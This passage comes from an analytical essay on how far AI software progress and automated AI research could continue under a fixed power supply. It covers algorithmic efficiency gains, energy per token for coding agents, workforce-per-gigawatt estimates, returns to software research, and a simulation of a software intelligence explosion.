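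Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, taken as the training budget of a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The gain from one other change also grows with scale. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, was to spend additional computation mainly on making models larger. In 2022 researchers showed that the amount of data should grow just as fast as model size. This correction, called Chinchilla scaling, gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. The remaining innovations contribute a further 2.6-fold. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

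The 3,360-fold gain at the frontier averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, and the 76-fold gain at small scale averages 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues give the paper's frontier rate as 2.5-fold, somewhat above the figure in its revised text. The frontier estimate is fragile because it extrapolates nearly five orders of magnitude beyond experiments that took three days on eight older chips. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

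These results weaken the case for extrapolating past software progress to fixed hardware, because part of the measured progress came from existing ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year but no new ideas. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

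However, a power cap would not push developers back to small models. They could still carry out runs of 10^26 operations, where the transformer keeps its full advantage, and a new idea of the same kind would improve efficiency immediately. But such ideas are rare. On the paper's figures for a fixed 2023 budget, improvements after the switch to transformers raised efficiency only about 9.5-fold over six years, or 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, software efficiency would double in a little under two years, compared with the six months that Eth and Davidson estimate. The true rate was probably higher, since the calculation leaves out better data and all progress in later training.

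Researchers may also struggle to find the next large improvement if its benefits barely show in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy limits could substantially slow algorithmic progress. The GPT-2 contest is somewhat reassuring, because Gundlach found that its improvements gave almost the same benefit in a model twelve times larger. Developers also later used Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But no contest entry is clearly an idea like the transformer, whose value keeps growing with scale.

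### Improvements found by AI

AI systems now find some software improvements themselves. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that leading models failed to match the speed of successive GPT-2 contest records even when given detailed explanations of the code changes. By April 2026, the contest had credited four records to AI agents working with human partners. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though one agent found a bug, unnoticed for months, that made the code ignore a setting. *Aster* (2026) lists the size of three of these gains. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* announced another gain, which cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

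Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its system AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule work across Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training overall by 1%. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* cites a much larger Anthropic figure of about 52-fold for how much Claude can speed up training code.

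| AI system | What it improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Locus, Hiverge, Aster | GPT-2 contest record | 0.9%, 1.3%, 1.6% |
| Recursive | GPT-2 contest record | 2.8% |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini training time | 1% |
| Recursive | NanoChat, another small-model training task | 1.3-fold |
| Claude | Training code in Anthropic's test | About 52-fold |

The size of the gain probably depends more on the starting code than on the AI. Unoptimised code can leave room for a 50-fold gain, but frontier developers do not train their models with such code. The 1–3% gains on code that experts had already tuned are therefore a better guide to what AI could save at a full data centre, although many such gains can add up.

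METR (2026) estimated what improvements of this kind cost. Interviews with two frequent contestants suggested that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500. METR then had several AI agents try to improve on a March 2026 record. The only gains GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but once spending passed a few thousand dollars at most, people achieved more for the same money. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted many of these experiments, but the figure suggests that automated researchers could use much more power to test ideas than to think of them.

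Agents have done better in another of the contest's tracks, which counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents carry out about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

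People later set a record of 2,600 steps. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models started from 3,290 steps without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record in under nine days. Again, no model produced a fundamentally new method. The better models succeeded by testing ideas more carefully, for example by returning to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. This kind of work could yield steady savings under a power cap, but AI has yet to find a change on the scale of the transformer.

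### Why a faster algorithm may not save power

AI has also made discoveries in the theory of computation, but these may save little electricity. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying very large matrices in fewer steps than any known method. In November it added a proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent of matrix multiplication exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. The ordinary method needs about 2n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Under the new result, the number can grow as slowly as n^2.25 for very large n.

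An exponent describes growth and leaves out the constant in front. Suppose that a method needs k × 2n^2.25 operations. It beats the ordinary one only when

n^0.75 > k, or n > k^(4/3).

If k is 1,000, the matrices must have more than 10,000 rows before the new method saves anything. If k is a million, they need more than 100 million rows. The matrices in today's models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

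A method that saves operations might not save energy. Memory access uses far more energy than arithmetic, so a method that stores many intermediate results could use more power despite doing fewer calculations. AI chips also have circuits built for the ordinary method, and rearranging a calculation can magnify rounding errors, a serious problem in 8-bit or 4-bit work. Everyday improvements to training save energy more dependably. In the GPT-2 contest, Gundlach found that nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations.

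### Chinese developers as a test case

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese models are competitive. In Prime Intellect's optimiser experiment, the Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap to the human record, more than any other model except two from Anthropic. If Chinese developers had kept up with American ones on a fixed stock of chips, that would be strong evidence that software can make up for missing hardware.

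Chinese developers' computing power kept growing under the export controls, though more slowly than it otherwise would have. They bought the chips that the rules allowed, including versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese companies made their own. They could also rent capacity abroad. The controls are therefore at best a test of a loose cap on computing power.

The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 did not have to make every discovery themselves. Both models were trained with Muon, an optimizer that came from a public contest, and any developer can read published papers or learn from the behaviour of stronger models. A company that follows others can therefore improve quickly with little experimental compute. If a power cap applied to every developer, there would be no leader with more hardware for the others to learn from.

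China was also short of chips, not electricity. In that situation, it makes sense to keep old or inefficient chips running and accept the higher power use. Under a power cap, developers would instead scrap working chips to free up power for better ones. China's experience is therefore better evidence about how a developer short of chips can stay close behind the leaders than about how fast the leaders would advance if everyone's power stopped growing.

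## How many automated researchers a gigawatt can run

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. If every token uses a known amount of energy, and a day of research takes a known number of tokens, the size of the workforce that a power supply can support is

researchers = (power × 86,400 seconds per day ÷ joules per token) ÷ tokens per researcher-day.

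The result is in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output over the same period, so a researcher-day matches what a human researcher produces in an eight-hour workday.

One gigawatt supplies 8.64 × 10^13 joules a day. At 1 joule per token and 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, it supports about 170 million automated researchers at 6 watts each. At 10 joules per token and 5 million tokens per researcher-day, it supports about 1.7 million at 580 watts each. Both pairs of inputs are plausible, so a narrower estimate requires measuring energy per token and tokens per researcher-day. Both counts assume the whole gigawatt goes to running models, with none left for experiments.

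### Energy per token

A model processes its input many tokens at a time and stores the intermediate results in a cache, so it does not have to process the same text again. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must load the model's parameters and read the cached results for all the earlier text. They can load the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but they must read a separate cache for each user. Larger batches therefore reduce the energy used per token, while longer contexts increase it. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) centres on this distinction.

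*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) measured the energy used by AI chips across 46 models. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) measured a whole server with two chips and found that readings from the chips alone missed 41–45% of the energy.

| Model and work | Energy per output token | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, chat, largest batch | 0.15 J | Chips |
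| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning, largest batch | 0.31 J | Chips |
| Qwen3.8-27B, chat, about 20 requests at once | 0.92 J | Server |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning, one problem at a time | 30 J | Server |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one coding agent | 58 J | Server |

The last row is for an agent, a model that repeatedly writes commands, runs them and reads the results. It used 58 J per token, 63 times as much as the busy chat server, mostly because it ran alone on the machine. Its context also kept growing, and the server kept drawing power while the agent's commands ran. A developer with thousands of agents would batch them, so that figure is too high for a full data centre. But 0.31 J is too low, because it leaves out the rest of the site and comes from problems with short inputs.

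Even a small model uses much more energy per token when its context is long. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula to measurements of 13 models and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating one more output token takes 0.20 J with 5,000 tokens of context and 2.35 J with 68,000, the median for requests from GitHub's coding agent. Caching saves the model from reprocessing old text, but the chips still have to read the cache for every new token, which takes 86% of the energy in a typical cached request.

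### Tokens in a day of agent work

The best public record of what agents do all day is Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*. They logged eight months of their own and other developers' use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests, or 348 eight-hour days. Dividing the totals by 348 gives an average agent-day of

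- 151 million tokens of cached input,
- 6.7 million tokens of fresh input, and
- 0.54 million tokens of output.

An agent rereads about 280 tokens of old context for each token it writes. Other logs look similar. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of Claude's input came from the cache, and in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the text the user saw was 0.4% of all tokens processed.

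So the same day's work can correctly be counted as half a million tokens or 158 million. Mixing up the two ways of counting explains much of the disagreement over tokens per researcher-day, but not all of it. In an online debate in 2026, a central guess for eight hours of human-equivalent work, cached tokens included, fell from 140 million to about 10 million after evidence emerged on what analysts' routine tasks cost. At the rate in Zhu and colleagues' logs, an agent gets through 10 million tokens in half an hour. That is believable for a day's worth of building charts or spreadsheet models, which agents do quickly, but would be surprisingly little for a day of difficult debugging.

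### A count for current models

Epoch AI's analysis of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, has enough detail to estimate roughly how much energy an average agent-day uses. If each GB200 chip draws 1.2 kW, the 72 chips in a rack draw 86 kW. The whole site, including the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling, draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, so each rack accounts for about 210 kW.

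Reading the cache usually uses the most energy. Kimi stores about 35 kilobytes for each token of context, and the average step in Zhu and colleagues' logs had 154,000 tokens of context. The chips therefore read 5.4 gigabytes to write one token. At 30% of the rack's rated memory speed, the rate Epoch AI found in practice, the read occupies the rack for 31 millionths of a second and uses 6.6 J.

Epoch AI estimates that the 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 500 million output tokens a second if every request had 128,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 of output. Those racks would need about 11 GW, allowing for the GB300's somewhat higher power draw. This works out to 22 J for each output token and its 128 input tokens combined, so each fresh input token uses at most 0.17 J.

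Finally, loading the parameters takes about 610 J each time. Shared among 1,000 agents, that is 0.6 J per output token.

Most providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed when memory is the limit. The last column of the table assumes cache reading and parameter loading each take a third as long per token.

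| Energy per agent-day | One token per pass | Three tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reading cached context | 3.5 MJ | 1.2 MJ |
| Processing fresh input | 1.1 MJ | 1.1 MJ |
| Loading parameters to write output | 0.3 MJ | 0.1 MJ |
| Total | 5.0 MJ | 2.4 MJ |
| Average power for one agent-day per day | 58 W | 28 W |
| Agent-days per day from 1 GW | 17 million | 36 million |

Since agents can work around the clock, 17 million agent-days need only about 6 million agents running at once.

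An independent estimate is close to this. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated energy use separately for fresh input, cached input and output, then applied those estimates to his own Claude Code sessions. His result was about 1,300 watt-hours a day, as Hunner (2026) reports. That is 4.7 MJ, or over 4,000 times the 0.3 watt-hours that Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives for a typical chatbot query. At that rate, one gigawatt could supply 18 million people. However, Couch had no measurements of Claude, so the match is partly luck.

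Kimi K2.6 is well behind the best models, which are probably larger. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit while Kimi sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run. If it also uses nearly four times as much energy, a gigawatt supports roughly 5 to 10 million agent-days a day, at 100 to 220 watts each. This is the most useful range for a frontier model of spring 2026, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It assumes that the site is always full, which makes the estimate too high, and that the chips always draw their rated power, which makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

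### Published workforce estimates

Two published estimates start from computing capacity instead of electricity. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models. They used two methods to estimate daily token output, one based on how many tokens GPT-5 could produce on those chips and the other on the number of ChatGPT messages, and combined the results into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

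They then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a day of one person's work. The first is based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

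Chan and colleagues used the same approach with a token count from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction.

| Estimate for OpenAI | Tokens per day | Tokens per worker-day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
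| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Chan and colleagues, full range | 10 trillion | 50,000–5 million | 2–200 million |

Epoch AI combined its two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Running 480,000 H100s takes roughly 0.8 GW of site power, so the median is close to 9 million workers per gigawatt, at 3.7 J per token. That falls within the range calculated above for a frontier model, which is slightly reassuring, although Epoch AI's interval is so wide that some overlap was likely.

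The figure of 80 million deserves the least weight, because no one knows how to convert a person's silent thoughts into model output, and Epoch AI itself warns against relying on a one-to-one ratio. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens is close to the average of 540,000 output tokens per agent-day in Zhu and colleagues' logs. But it measures how much the models wrote during a run, which doesn't establish that they achieved what a researcher would have in a day. Both estimates also divide a general token capacity by the length of the work without separately accounting for long contexts, which Epoch AI notes would lower the output of the chips in its estimate.

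### What OpenAI's extra agents have achieved

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that total agent running time in the company's research organisation was below total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Willison, describing OpenAI's chart, puts the median at about $50 in April and $150 in June.

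Spending by the median researcher thus rose about fourfold in the roughly two months after June, and agent time per human workday at least tripled. OpenAI does not claim that the organisation was doing the work of four times its staff, which would be true if every agent-workday were worth a researcher-day. It reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but adds that its supply of computing power had also grown considerably, and it expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these. Agents succeeded at more tasks than before, and researchers asked for less help in one of the main support channels. None of these measures gives a ratio of extra research to extra compute, so the value of an agent-workday in researcher-days is still unknown.

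The spending figures suggest that agent-days at the frontier are expensive. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives at least $300 per agent-workday, compared with $116 in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Willison guesses that the late-July jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which may have cost more to run. If energy use rose in proportion to spending, a gigawatt would support about 2 to 4 million agent-days a day instead of 5 to 10 million.

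### From agent-days to research

Models cannot do some tasks no matter how many tokens they use. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. For such a task, the number of tokens per researcher-day is in effect infinite. A count in the millions therefore covers only the tasks that agents can do, and OpenAI's human staff still have to do the rest.

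Failed runs increase the compute needed for tasks that agents complete only some of the time. If a run succeeds with probability s and a failure uses as much compute as a success, each success takes 1/s runs on average. A 50% success rate therefore halves the effective workforce, assuming someone can tell which runs failed.

Checking and steering agents takes human time. Over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If each agent-day took only 15 minutes of a person's attention, supervising five million agent-days of work per day would occupy more than 150,000 people full-time. Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at the frontier companies in the thousands. If agents needed as much supervision as they do today, a developer would run out of people to supervise them long before it used a full gigawatt.

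Long reasoning also uses more energy per task. In Luo and colleagues' tests, letting the model reason at length before answering increased the number of tokens by 21% on easier mathematics problems and 75% on harder ones, at almost the same energy per token. The gains in accuracy diminish as energy use rises. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their formula with published scores on a mathematics contest and found that one small model's accuracy rose from 2% to 28% for 4.5 times the energy, while going from 28% to 44% took a further 2.3-fold increase. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that joules per token can fall while this happens, because a longer answer spreads the fixed energy used to read the question over more tokens. Joules per completed task is a safer measure.

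A developer can also choose between many slow researchers and fewer fast ones. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five but made each user wait longer for every token. Limiting the chips' power saves much less energy. In Luo and colleagues' chat test, lowering the limit from 400 to 300 watts per chip cut energy per token by only 4%. Agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs spent about 60% of their response time waiting for commands and other tools to finish, which faster token generation would not shorten.

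Even if agents were perfectly reliable, research output would not grow in proportion to their number. Chan and colleagues warn that a larger workforce duplicates effort, that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many there are. These limits would probably be worse for ten million copies of a model than for ten million people, because the copies share the same knowledge and blind spots.

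### Larger models and cheaper ones

A larger model usually needs more energy per token, but energy rises more slowly than size. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that a model with 70 billion parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion. The small model probably left much of the server idle, so the increase would be steeper in a full data centre. The number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more than its total size. Chung and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time needed 3.6 times less energy per token than an ordinary model of about the same total size. Total size still matters because a larger model needs more chips to hold it. A model using 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters needed more chips, and more energy, than an ordinary model with 32 billion.

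Newer chips also raise the count, but estimates of the gain differ by source. Chung and colleagues found that, at equal speed, Nvidia's B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100, enough to run about 1.5 times as many agents on the same power. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output on recorded agent sessions. Both Nvidia figures are the vendor's best cases, although a rack of 72 linked chips does have a real advantage with large models and long contexts. The two figures come from different tests, so they should not be multiplied into a 600-fold gain.

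Software changes can let the chips already installed run more agents. In the estimate for Kimi, halving the average context would cut the energy used per agent-day from 5.0 to 3.2 MJ when the model writes one token per pass, so a gigawatt would support 27 million agent-days instead of 17 million. Agents could shorten their context by summarising old material more often, but they might lose something they need later.

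Developers may prefer to use such savings to run a better model. If inference took a tenth as much energy, a gigawatt that supports 5 million agent-days could support 50 million with the same model, or still 5 million with a model that takes ten times as much energy to run. The second option would not increase the number of agents, but it would be better if the new model could finish tasks that the old one never completes.

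## Returns to software research when hardware stops growing

More efficient software lets a fixed power supply run more automated researchers, but new improvements become harder to find because the easier ones have already been found. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### The growth equation

Economists often model this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

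dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the growth rate of software quality, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Once software quality has doubled, the same team achieves half its earlier growth rate.

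While people do the research, E rises only as fast as companies can hire. If A and E have both grown at steady rates, the right-hand side must have stayed constant, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of E. So

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E.

The returns to software research are the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles. In principle, anyone with good historical records of both can calculate this number.

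Full automation ties E to A. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Then E = kA, where k depends on how much computing power the researchers have, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

When λ is larger than β, or equivalently r > 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as A rises. When r = 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and when r < 1, it slows.

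### Acceleration and fade

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, which make r about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone have been taking to double training efficiency.

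For the pace to rise tenfold, software must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this with the results for lower values of r, which come from reducing λ while β stays at 1.01.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
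|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.83 | 4.5 months | 7.2 months | 12 months | 5.7 years |
| 0.46 | 4.5 months | 20 months | 7.6 years | 23 years |

Even with r at 0.83, software improves 512-fold in under six years. Progress slows gradually when r is only a little below 1, so whether r is above or below 1 matters less over the first few doublings than the word "explosion" suggests.

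In the top row, any number of doublings takes less than 19 months in total, and the equation gives infinite software quality by the end of that time. This is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. Economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, but nobody knows how far it holds for growth this fast.

The 17-month estimate also depends on a doubtful value of λ. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2.6, although larger teams normally duplicate more work. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than they constrain either exponent, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, the pace would take about 37 months to rise tenfold, and software would have to improve a millionfold in that time.

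### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used records from Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers measure how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much, and measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values above 1 remain possible.

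There is much less data on other fields. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers and linear programming, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress and counts of publishing authors. It started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated on that single data point. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but never by a statistically significant margin.

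Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the same method with counts of papers and added language models. For language models, they also tried a more direct measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. The last row of the table comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They adjusted Epoch AI's figure for vision to fit a world where computing power has stopped growing.

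| Estimate | Research input counted | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | Publishing authors | About 1.4 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | About 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision and reinforcement learning | Papers | At least 1.2 | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 |
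| Ho and Whitfill, language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | About 0.96 | None given |
| Davidson and Houlden, fixed computing power | Adjusted from vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals. Their inputs give 0.96, which is the growth rate of software efficiency (1.1) divided by a weighted average of the growth rates of computing power (1.3) and staff (0.85), with two-thirds of the weight on computing power. The growth rates are continuous and annual.

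These estimates are less independent than the number of rows suggests. Eth and Davidson also drew heavily on Epoch AI's work to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. The language-model estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.96 with a different measure of research input, which is a reason to distrust its fairly narrow interval. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an r of 0.32 for the whole US economy and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Returns to software research do look unusually high, but it is uncertain whether r exceeds 1, even without a power cap.

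### Correcting for the growth of hardware

All the AI estimates use data from years when hardware was growing. A simple model therefore attributes progress to additional researchers when it came from additional experiments or, as with the transformer, from larger runs. This makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed power supply.

Ho and Whitfill offer a simple correction. Suppose that total research input is

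L^(1−ε) × K^ε,

where L is research labour, K is experimental compute and ε (epsilon) is the weight on compute. If K stops growing, doubling the labour no longer doubles the total input, and the value that decides whether progress accelerates falls from r to (1 − ε) × r. In a competitive market, ε should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a share of 59%, which rises to about 75% when Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, include their equity and use a broader definition of research. They settled on two-thirds. That cuts every r to a third of its value, and all their central estimates end up below 1. The 1.39 in the worked example would become 0.46, the bottom row of the first table.

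Davidson and Houlden also correct for fixed hardware and still reach 1.2. They get there in steps.

| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for vision | – | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as extra researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Count improvements made after pre-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experimental compute | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Remove the chance to explore new hardware scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
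| Allow for easy gains used up by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months when researchers could use growing hardware, while OpenAI found that the efficiency of reaching a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months.

Together, the two hardware steps divide r by about 2.4, close to Ho and Whitfill's factor of three. Most of the disagreement comes from the steps above them, especially the doubling for capability. Davidson and Houlden argue that more efficient training yields a smarter model, and that smarter researchers are worth more than extra researchers at the old level of ability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they chose 2. Without this doubling, the same adjustments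 give an r of about 0.6.

They also estimated r from gains in running efficiency alone, and got 1 to 2. But this estimate leaves out both reductions for fixed hardware, which would lower the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. On present evidence, then, a self-sustaining acceleration under a power cap depends on AI researchers becoming more capable, since reducing the compute needed to run the same researchers would probably not be enough.

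Several other factors may bias estimates of r downward. If university researchers contributed to progress in language models, estimates based only on AI companies leave out part of the research input. University staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of research input and raise the estimate of r. Reasoning models may also have sped up software progress, which older growth rates would not reflect. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might find ways to use less experimental compute, for example by predicting the results of large runs better from small ones. If so, a correction based on past spending is too large.

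The equation leaves out data. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass automatic checks. Many AI research tasks can also be checked automatically, so data is a smaller worry for the feedback loop than for fields such as biology, where feedback takes longer and costs more.

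A power cap still allows better chips. Suppose that they raise the computation available, both for running researchers and for their experiments, at a rate n. With AI doing all the research and r × (1 − ε) below 1, software growth settles in the long run at

r × n ÷ (1 − r × (1 − ε)).

A site that replaces a third of its chips each year increases its compute by about 32% a year, or 0.40 doublings. If r is 1.39 and ε is two-thirds, software would then double about once a year. That is much slower than the recent pace, but it would continue as long as chips kept improving at the same rate.

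### A simulation with computing power held constant

The value of r determines only whether progress accelerates after automation is complete. To estimate how much progress would follow, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation that begins when AI takes over all research at one company. They assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation holds computing power constant.

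Their illustration starts with 30,000 such systems, equivalent to 900,000 researchers. If each agent-day were worth a researcher-day, a spring 2026 frontier model could do that much work on roughly 90 to 180 MW. Systems that matched top researchers at everything might well need more power, but supplying it would not be an obvious obstacle at the start.

The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
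|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r, already reduced for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in the growth rate, in doublings, from doubling parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The immediate speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because extra researchers duplicate work and compete for the same experimental compute. Five AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite guessed that total progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Their average guess is equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Other methods mostly gave estimates of 15- to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier, weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

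They assume that software currently doubles every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. This is twice as fast as the six months that Eth and Davidson estimate for software efficiency, because it again counts gains in capability as extra researchers. After each doubling, the simulation multiplies the doubling time by

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

and reduces r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. At the medians, the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first. r then drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or roughly two orders of magnitude, and progress begins to slow. So in the middle case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump and the feedback loop adds little.

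Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates. They estimate that software contributed half of that progress, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of total progress.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
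|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

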